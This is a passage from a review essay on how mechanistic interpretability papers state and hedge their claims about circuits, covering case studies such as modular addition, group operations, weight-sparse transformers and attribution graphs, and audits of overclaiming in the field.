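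Nanda and colleagues limit the claim in their abstract to "these networks", so Zhong and colleagues' discovery of a different algorithm in a different architecture doesn't contradict it. But in the discussion, Nanda and colleagues describe the task itself as "solved with a single circuit". They had not searched for other circuits, and Zhong and colleagues found that networks often run several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge in the discussion that they studied only small networks and one simple task, but they don't mention that another algorithm might be possible.

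"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" concludes that the general solution forms gradually. It reports how well a partly trained network performs using only the key frequencies, and this performance started to improve well before accuracy on new examples did. The measure tracks which frequencies the network uses, so the conclusion does not depend on whether the network multiplies or averages.

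Zhong and colleagues hedge their claims well. They describe some networks as fitting neither the Clock nor the Pizza algorithm. They say that near-identical responses to a and b can rule out the Clock, but they call a strong dependence on a − b only "highly suggestive" of the Pizza.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later argued that these different solutions are the same algorithm at a more abstract level. This need not conflict with the distinction between Clock and Pizza. Both place numbers on circles and give a high score to the answer that matches the sum, but they differ in the step between, so they count as one algorithm or two depending on the level of detail.

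Later papers describe the original study's findings with varying confidence. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) says the study found "strong evidence" for an algorithm in a one-layer transformer, which is more cautious than "fully reverse engineer". In their 2026 review, Barez and colleagues write that analysis of such networks "recovers the learned algorithm", and their passage on grokking does not mention the Pizza algorithm.

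### Two explanations of the same group networks

The next dispute concerned more general tasks. A group is a set of items with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, subject to a few conditions. Numbers under modular addition form a group, and so do the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, called S₅, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

*A Toy Model of Universality* proposes an explanation meant to cover all such groups, because Fourier transforms, the basis of the explanation above, are "specific to the modular addition task". In this account, the network represents items as matrices, and multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the items. For modular addition, these are rotation matrices, which consist of sines and cosines.

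In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), other researchers recreated the same setup for S₅ and S₆ but "came to different conclusions". Their explanation starts from single neurons. Suppose a neuron checks whether two rearrangements together move the object in position 1 to position 4. It receives one number that depends only on where the first rearrangement sends position 1, and another that depends only on which position the second sends to 4. If these positions match, the numbers cancel and the neuron stays silent. If they don't, the neuron can raise the scores of the 96 rearrangements in S₅ that do not move 1 to 4. Enough neurons of this kind can single out the right answer. (A coset is the mathematical name for a set of rearrangements that such a neuron treats alike.)

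A third paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), compared the two. It points out that the coset explanation "leaves several things unclear". The numbers might also cancel when the positions don't match, for example if a neuron gave positions 2 and 3 the same value. Many such accidents would make the network perform badly, so an explanation has to show that the network avoids them. Before judging the rival coset explanation, the paper gave a more precise version of it that holds under stronger conditions on the weights, which is a good way to handle a disagreement.

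This dispute is harder to settle by narrowing the scope of the claims than the one about the Clock and the Pizza, because both teams used the same setup. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's starting values can change the algorithm it learns, so two training runs with the same setup can still produce different mechanisms. The cleanest comparison would test both explanations on the same trained network.

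The phrase "different conclusions" also leaves it unclear whether the explanations are incompatible. A description of how a neuron groups its inputs and a description of which matrices the network represents could both be true of the same weights. Authors who reject an earlier explanation should therefore name the part they think is false.

### A call for continuous review

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this dispute as their main example in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. Both original papers had passed peer review. In their account, the third paper showed that each was partly correct and that the two could not be compared because their methods differed. They think such uncertainty is unacceptable for people who must decide whether to rely on a finding in medicine or another area where mistakes are dangerous.

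Their position paper, published at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, proposes a system to complement peer review. It would have three parts:

- a public platform where researchers post critiques, replications, negative results and partial results, and can revise them at any time;
- guidelines that grow out of the practices that prove useful there;
- a record of the experiments, assumptions and earlier claims on which each claim depends.

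Much of this material already exists, but researchers tend to leave it in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where others may never find it. A permanent record would help with most of the cases in this section. Someone who looked up the modular addition result would also find the Pizza algorithm, and the indirect-object circuit would be listed with its alternatives. The record would also list the assumptions each claim depends on, so if a later experiment undermined one, readers could see which other claims to recheck.

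Lan and colleagues cite precedents from other fields, such as the minimum reporting standard for microarray experiments in biology. They also anticipate the objection that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Guidelines should set only minimal requirements, remain open to revision, and serve as one consideration among many.

Good guidelines will be hard to write, as one of Lan and colleagues' own formulas shows. To check that every component of a circuit is necessary, they suggest requiring that the circuit match the model less well whenever any single component is removed. The pair {A, B} in the OR network fails this check because either component is sufficient alone. A guideline based on the formula could therefore lead researchers to discard the backup heads that Wang and colleagues deliberately included. The platform would also depend on people contributing to it, as Lan and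 colleagues acknowledge. Progress on the dispute about groups required a new mathematical analysis, which comments on the two papers might not have produced.

### Necessary and sufficient circuits in sparse models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make circuits easier to understand by training models in which most weights are zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible completions, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a chosen loss. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary models of similar overall ability.

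One paper's introduction states that the circuits are "necessary and sufficient for the model's behavior on these tasks". The same sentence explains this strong wording by reporting that setting everything outside the circuit to its average value preserves performance on the task, while deleting the circuit severely harms it. Readers can thus see what the researchers did and on what range of tasks.

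The claim is limited in two ways. First, the standard target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of roughly 86% on the right completion, and a circuit can reach it without making the same errors as the full model. The researchers also rescaled each circuit's outputs after the search, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. Second, a necessary and sufficient circuit can still be incomplete, and they did not test all the combinations of components needed to show completeness.

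"Smallest" is also approximate, because the search often left unnecessary parts in the circuit, some of which the researchers removed by hand. They ran 256 searches for each combination of model and task to find good settings. Other teams could use searches like these to report how much the successful circuits overlap, with little extra work.

In one circuit, the researchers removed a layer that contributed to the computation. The circuit decides whether to close one list or two. An attention layer counts opening brackets by averaging a signal over the text so far, and a later layer checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. A layer between them amplifies the count, and one of its heads does essentially the same counting again. The researchers showed that they could replace this middle layer's contribution with a multiple of the earlier layer's with little loss of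 performance. They then left the middle layer out and strengthened the earlier one to compensate.

Simplifying the circuit makes it easier to describe, but the circuit no longer includes everything the model uses. Gao and colleagues warn in a footnote that such simplifications can hide other computations, and explain in an appendix why this one is probably harmless, but a reader of the main diagram could easily miss both.

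One circuit paper matches its confidence to the evidence well. It uses "confident" for the circuit that closes strings, "reasonably confident" for the one that counts brackets, and "believe" for its account of how a model tracks a variable's type. It usually adds that the claim applies to its task distribution. Using "shows" for all three would have hidden these differences.

The bracket circuit also led to a successful prediction about the unpruned model. If the model averages over the text, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as flat. The unpruned model made this mistake with no internal values overwritten, so ablation can't have caused it. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which makes the finding more general. But those models may use a different circuit, so the mistake alone can't identify this one.

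Gao and colleagues put their most important hedges late in the paper. They call mean ablation an imperfect measure of faithfulness in the limitations section, and say in an appendix that the circuits are "by no means maximally faithful". Their standard is causal scrubbing, which requires that any values the explanation treats as equivalent be interchangeable, and that values it treats as irrelevant be replaceable by any others the model produces. The circuits do not fully meet this standard, and in early tests even the second requirement was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The introduction's claim of "necessary and sufficient" might therefore not hold under a different ablation, and the introduction could have said so in a few words.

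The paper gives a reason for choosing mean ablation. In one task, the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so copying activations between them would never reveal the part of the circuit that handles the name. Replacing activations with their averages over all the training text removes the information about the name, so the circuit has to include the part that handles it.

Follow-up work supports the claim that these models are easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have understandable roles on their own, unlike weights in ordinary models. It also notes that one weight can contribute to several circuits in different ways. These findings fit the original paper's title but do not address whether each task has only one circuit.

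### Attribution graphs for single prompts

In March 2025, Anthropic published two companion papers about a method for tracing a model's steps on one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models.

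The method analyses a substitute for the model. The researchers train a replacement for the MLP layers that uses up to 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they add correction terms, called error nodes, that make up the difference between the replacement and the original. They then draw an attribution graph of how the active features affect one another and the output, and prune it to its most influential parts.

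With the error nodes included, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original by construction. Ameisen and colleagues say this match is therefore no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Without the error nodes, the largest replacement for a smaller test model predicted the same next word as the original in about half of cases. The prompts excluded easy words, which the original predicted very confidently.

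*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* puts its strongest hedges in the introduction, directly after its main findings. Lindsey and colleagues write that the method gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They call their examples "existence proofs", admit that the selection is biased towards successes, and describe the graphs as hypotheses to be tested on the real model.

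"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" includes an alternative mechanism in its claim about how a model names a state capital. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The paper's attribution graph shows a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". But the graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the paper concludes that two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" a shortcut. It later describes such parallel mechanisms as "the rule, not the exception", so finding another path would not refute its conclusion.

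Some of the paper's general statements go further than existence proofs allow. The introduction says that the model "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps", but a selection of successful examples can't show how often it does. The paper also presents compelling evidence that the model plans rhymes in advance, but a note adds that the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They can't tell whether the model didn't plan in the rest or their method missed the planning. The main claim could have included the qualifier "in about half of the poems we studied".

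The papers test their graphs in several ways, but they use some familiar terms in new senses. Ameisen and colleagues' "completeness score" measures how much of the influence in a graph comes from features rather than error nodes. It averaged 0.80 for their best replacement of the test model before pruning. Elsewhere in this report, completeness is tested by removing subsets of a circuit, so a score of 0.80 does not mean that a circuit is 80% complete in that sense.

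The researchers say they deliberately did not test whether the simplified diagrams shown to readers are sufficient. The diagrams leave out features that are needed but uninteresting, such as those that represent that a prompt is about arithmetic. The researchers also treat strict necessity as too restrictive, because a mechanism can matter even when others could partly replace it. This is reasonable, but it means that a diagram shows what the researchers consider the interesting part of a mechanism, and a critic can't measure how much of the behaviour it accounts for.

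The researchers check whether changing features in the real model has the effects that the graph predicts. When they made the same change in the real model and in the replacement model used to build the graph, the results one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean changes in exactly the same direction). The differences grew over later layers. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed several features at once and reported the layer that gave the largest effect. They conclude that their descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level". They warn that some of the agreement is automatic because the intervention holds earlier layers at fixed values, so they give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

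The limitations section of *Circuit Tracing* gives specific examples where the method fails. The method's graphs take the model's attention as given and do not explain why the model attends to one word and not another. Ameisen and colleagues describe the graphs as "essentially useless" in many cases that depend on attention. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answers "B" because features mark B as correct, but not how the model determined that 1945 was right. In the graph for a disguised request for harmful code, almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes.

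Later announcements were still somewhat cautious. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps, but also describes the method as a way to "trace the thoughts" of a model. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the work. The original papers had encouraged such work by calling the method a stepping stone and predicting that something better would replace it.

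### The five cases compared

The papers in the table all describe their interventions and the tasks or prompts they used, except those on group operations, which the table covers only as a dispute. The table therefore doesn't compare papers on whether they give these details.

| Case | How it describes the finding | Sufficiency, necessity and completeness | Alternatives admitted | Where the main hedges are | Room for later findings |
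|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | "A circuit" in the title | Sufficient (87%). Necessity shown only for parts. Failed the hardest completeness test | Backup heads | Abstract, introduction, results | Yes |
| Nanda and colleagues | "The algorithm" | Key frequencies sufficient and necessary. No search for other circuits | None | Discussion | Yes for their networks, no for the task |
| Group operations | Two rival explanations | The dispute is about what neurons compute | Partly reconciled by a third paper | Spread across three papers | Unclear, since the explanations may be compatible |
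| Gao and colleagues | "The smallest circuit" for a task | Sufficient and necessary under mean ablation. Completeness not tested | Redundant parts, removed by hand | Limitations, footnotes, appendices | Yes for other circuits, less for other ablations |
| Ameisen and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues | Mechanisms on single prompts | Partial sufficiency of the substitute model. Diagrams not tested for it | Parallel paths on almost every prompt | Introduction, limitations | Yes, apart from some general statements |

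## What audits of many papers found

Five well-known cases can't show how often interpretability papers claim more than their experiments support. The two position papers that propose reforms tried to measure this. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims with the methods behind them, while Lin and Liu looked for stated assumptions. Both found a mismatch between language and evidence, but neither established how often authors hedge.

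### Wording compared with method

Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims from 50 papers that appeared between 2021 and 2026. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, read each paper in full, extracted its claims and placed each claim on the causal ladder twice, once for the method and once for the wording. Training a probe to read information from activations counts as association (1), ablation and activation patching count as intervention (2), and causal scrubbing or a proof of uniqueness counts as counterfactual (3). For wording, a codebook listed typical phrases, such as "correlates with" (1), "mediates" (2), and "encodes", "performs" or "the circuit" (3). The score for each claim is

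gap = max(0, wording − method).

A team gets 3 − 2 = 1 if it patches some attention heads and calls them "the circuit", and 3 − 1 = 2 if it trains a probe and reports that the model "encodes" something.

Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 76 had a gap of one and 23 had a gap of two. Together these are 53.5% of the claims, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. For 12 claims, the gap came only from a definite article or a conventional verb. Counting those 12 as having no gap lowers the figure to 47.0%.

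| Type of paper | Papers | Average share of claims with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | 16 | 0.64 |
| Locating knowledge in a model | 3 | 0.50 |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 5 | 0.45 |
| Applied work | 7 | 0.35 |
| Other | 19 | 0.47 |

Circuit papers had the highest rate, which is unsurprising because they mostly use interventions and the codebook places "the circuit" on the top rung.

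Gaps appeared in 53.3% of claims from abstracts and 52.9% of claims from main texts. Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign that strong wording is a convention of the field rather than a result of limited space in abstracts. But only 51 claims came from main texts, so the difference between the two rates is uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way, even if we treat every claim as independent. Main texts could be noticeably more or less careful than abstracts.

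The audit names two papers as examples of good wording. One evaluates sparse autoencoders and reports that they "struggle to reach baseline", and the other says that probes for monitoring a deployed model "may be promising". Both describe how well a method performed. A circuit paper can't simply copy this wording, because its aim is to describe what happens inside the model.

A gap also doesn't mean that the evidence is weak. One unnamed paper in the audit is counted as having a gap because it uses the phrase "fully reverse-engineering" about an algorithm, although several groups have replicated its findings. The abstract of the modular addition study has similar wording, and Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, an online review of 13 mechanistic claims, places that study's result in its highest category. Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite their gap rate as evidence that findings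 in the field are untrustworthy.

### How the coding affects the result

The annotators had to code "may encode" as "encodes", so a hedge could lower the annotator's confidence score but not the gap. Joshi and colleagues chose this rule because someone who skims the abstract may remember the claim and forget the "may". But under this rule, a field that hedged every claim would get the same gap as one that hedged none.

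Of the 99 claims with a gap, the annotator noted an explicit hedge in only three. This count is the audit's best measure of hedging, but only a rough one. It comes from a general notes column, and the annotator, a model instructed to ignore hedges when scoring, may not have recorded them all. Caveats elsewhere in a paper also didn't affect the score. A paper that refers to "the circuit" in its abstract and acknowledges in its discussion that others may exist gets the same score as one that never mentions the possibility.

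To check the reliability of the coding, Joshi and colleagues had seven language models, including Opus again, classify the same claims. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.66 for the method but only 0.56 for the wording, below the threshold of 0.6 that they had set in advance. All seven models agreed on the strength of the wording for only about a third of the claims.

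The models also differed in how often they found a gap, from 34.4% of claims for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Opus found gaps in 41.9% of claims when given a single fixed prompt, 11.6 percentage points lower than in the original interactive session. A range of "between a third and two-thirds" fits the coding better than the 47% to 54% that Joshi and colleagues call robust, which reflects only whether one excuses certain phrases. The confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty because it accounts only for which papers were sampled.

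People had a limited role. They wrote the definitions, reviewed the worked examples and arranged for checks of 43 claims against the original papers. About 16% of these claims needed corrections, mostly to the location recorded for the claim. People judged the rungs of only about 25 claims. Agreement among language models is a poor substitute for human judgement, because models trained on similar texts can make the same mistakes. Outsiders can't easily look for such mistakes because the list of audited papers is not public.

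The scale itself also has problems. The codebook and the paper's own checklist classify "encodes" differently, so an author who trained a probe and followed the checklist could write "the model encodes plurality" and receive the largest possible gap. Under the codebook, authors who ablate a component and call it "necessary" receive a gap too, even though rerunning a deterministic network does establish necessity for that ablation on that prompt. The scale can also miss overclaims. "Ablating these heads degrades performance" gets no gap even if the researchers tested only one sentence template and the claim covers a whole task.

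### Missing assumptions

Lin and Liu chose ten papers on circuits, activation patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. A single coder answered four questions about each.

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and name its basis? | None did. Two made an explicit claim without a basis, and eight implied one |
| Does the main text state identification assumptions? | None had a dedicated section. Six discussed assumptions in part, and four did not |
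| Is there a test that could show an assumption to be false? | None had one. Three had a partial sensitivity analysis, and seven had nothing |
| Does a validation score, such as faithfulness, stand in for the assumptions? | Yes in five, partly in three, no in two |

The absence of dedicated sections is less serious than it sounds, because authors can state an assumption without giving it a heading, and the six papers with partial discussions suggest that many do. Ten hand-picked papers also can't show how common such sections are. Even if the ten had been a random sample, finding none would be compatible with up to about 26% of all papers having one, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

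The larger audit covered 30 papers and had two human coders, who saw only each paper's title, abstract, line of research, venue and year. They found no section dedicated to identification assumptions in any of the 30, but they could not have found one, because abstracts don't have sections. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they did not code full texts, yet they write in a figure caption that "0/30 papers contain a dedicated identification-assumptions section". That claim is about main texts the coders never read, so it goes beyond the evidence in the way Lin and Liu warn against.

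The coders also judged whether a validation score took the place of stated assumptions. Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements in two ways. Under the rule that favoured the milder label, a score replaced stated assumptions in 19 of the 30 papers, and under the more permissive rule it did in 26. The 19 included all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about misleading patches have made authors in that area more careful. This is plausible, but the groups are small, and an abstract of a couple of hundred words will often report a score and leave the assumptions for later in the paper.

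Agreement was low on the questions that mattered most. Cohen's kappa was 0.43 for the question about validation scores and 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. When another person recoded the 30 papers, kappa against the resolved labels was 0.25 and 0.08, respectively. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement about disclosure strengthens their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to recognise. But it could just as well mean that the coding rules don't make clear what counts as partial disclosure. High agreement that papers disclose nothing would also have supported their position, so the low agreement is weak evidence for it.

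### Mistakes about the audited papers

Lin and Liu name the ten papers they audited, so readers can check their descriptions, and several are wrong. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, but the indirect-object circuit has 26. They write that Bricken and colleagues (2023) attributed behaviour to features in GPT-2, but *Towards Monosemanticity* studied a small one-layer transformer. They list Atticus Geiger as an author of the paper on misleading subspace patches, but he co-wrote the reply that disputed it. They also say that Makelov and colleagues assumed the patched subspace was the only source of the effect, although that paper's purpose was to show how this assumption can fail.

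None of these slips changes a count in the table. A more serious error is that the audit lists Wang and colleagues as testing no assumptions, although their greedy search tested completeness. The number of papers that tested an assumption should therefore be at least one.

The finding that none of the ten papers has a dedicated section is probably correct, because headings are easy to check. The judgements about partial disclosure and testing need a second reader before anyone relies on them.

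### What the audits support about hedging

Together, the audits give reasonable evidence that readers can't infer the strength of an experiment from the verb in the claim. They also suggest that authors rarely state their causal assumptions in one place. They don't show how much authors hedge, because Joshi and colleagues scored claims as if the hedges were absent, and Lin and Liu's larger audit did not cover introductions, discussions or appendices, where many of the caveats in the five well-known cases appear.

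If readers ignore caveats, scoring claims without their hedges would be justified. A study of social science abstracts offers some support for this argument. Isch, Dörr and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), ran an experiment with 1,105 readers. The abstracts used causal language, although the studies they described could show only associations. According to Silicon Canals, readers then summarised the study in their own words.

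| Version of the abstract | Summaries that made a causal claim |
|---|---|
| Original causal wording | 71.3% |
| Original wording plus a note that the study could not establish causality | 64.2% |
| Original wording plus feedback, labelled as coming from AI, on the problems of interpretation | 59.4% |
| Rewritten in the language of association | 49.6% |

Changing the claim itself clearly worked better than leaving it alone. The note's effect is uncertain. The 7-point drop was not statistically significant, but each group had only a little over 200 people, and a simple calculation gives a 95% interval from a rise of about 2 points to a drop of about 16. The note did make readers less likely to agree, when asked directly, that the study provided causal evidence. Caveats may therefore affect how people answer questions about a study more than how they retell it.

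It is unclear how far this applies to circuit papers. The readers were American graduates and, as far as the researchers knew, not social scientists, whereas many readers of circuit papers work in the field. A specialist may understand "the circuit" as shorthand for the circuit the authors found, but a journalist or regulator probably won't.

### A better audit

An audit of medical research, *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022), avoids many of these problems. It assessed 1,170 articles from 18 journals. Two people reviewed each article independently, and a third reviewer used their answers to produce a final review. The reviewers copied out the sentence that linked cause and outcome, rated how strongly it implied causation, and separately recorded phrases such as "may be". They also assessed the full text of a third of the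 articles.

Haber and colleagues reasonably treated disagreement between reviewers as a finding about language, since over half of the reviewers thought that even "association" implied some causation. *Communicating research findings* similarly reports that many readers saw no major difference between "predicts", "increased with" and "affects", although it tested only three scenarios on a convenience sample. Joshi and colleagues' codebook places "predicts" on the bottom rung and "causally affects" on the middle one, so sorting claims by a list of verbs may create distinctions that readers don't make.

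An audit of circuit papers could start with a random sample from a published list. About 96 papers would be enough to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share that overstate their main claim, and 384 would reduce the margin to 5 points. For each claim, coders could fill in a record like the one below, which uses an invented example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "These heads may be the circuit for plural verbs" |
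| Place | Abstract |
| Meaning without hedges | This circuit is the only one |
| Hedge in the sentence | "may" |
| Hedge elsewhere | "We did not search for other circuits" (appendix) |
| What the experiment tested | The heads are sufficient to preserve the behaviour under mean ablation |

The auditors could use this record to calculate three rates of overstatement: one that ignores hedges, one that counts only hedges in the same sentence, and one that counts hedges anywhere in the paper. If the last rate were far lower than the others, authors would mostly need to move their caveats closer to their claims. If all three were high, they would need to add caveats or run more experiments.

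Coders need the full text because the abstract is a poor guide to the rest. In a sample of 200 veterinary studies, *Watch your language* found "increases" or "decreases" used as causal wording in the title or abstract of 50 papers (excluding statements of objectives) and in the main text of 110. But longer texts contain more claims, so they are more likely to include at least one strong one. The audit should therefore report the share of claims that are strong as well as the share of papers that contain one. In *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies*, Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues (2021) checked whether each paper's causal language was consistent, and they also had the submitted manuscripts and reviewers' reports. With similar material, auditors of circuit papers could find out whether peer review adds hedges or removes them.

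Two people who know the field should code each claim independently, with a third to settle disagreements. Ideally, whoever rates the wording shouldn't know what the experiment tested, since a coder who knows the evidence is strong may read the claim more generously. Language models can help extract claims and extend the coding to more papers. The model annotations for Joshi and colleagues cost about $139 in total, so the main expense would be the human coders' time. Auditors should first check the models against human coders on the same kind of paper and report how often the models miss a hedge.

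Finally, the auditors should test what readers conclude from a paper's abstract. They could randomly give people the original, the original with a caveat added, or a version with a narrower claim, and then ask questions that the paper's experiments can answer. For example, they could ask whether removing particular heads would stop the behaviour, or whether the researchers looked for another circuit. The participants should include interpretability researchers and people who might rely on their findings, and the auditors should report each group's results separately. About 90 readers per version would usually be enough to detect a fall in misreadings from 70% to 50%. Detecting an effect as small as the 7-point drop in the social science experiment would take nearly 700 per version.
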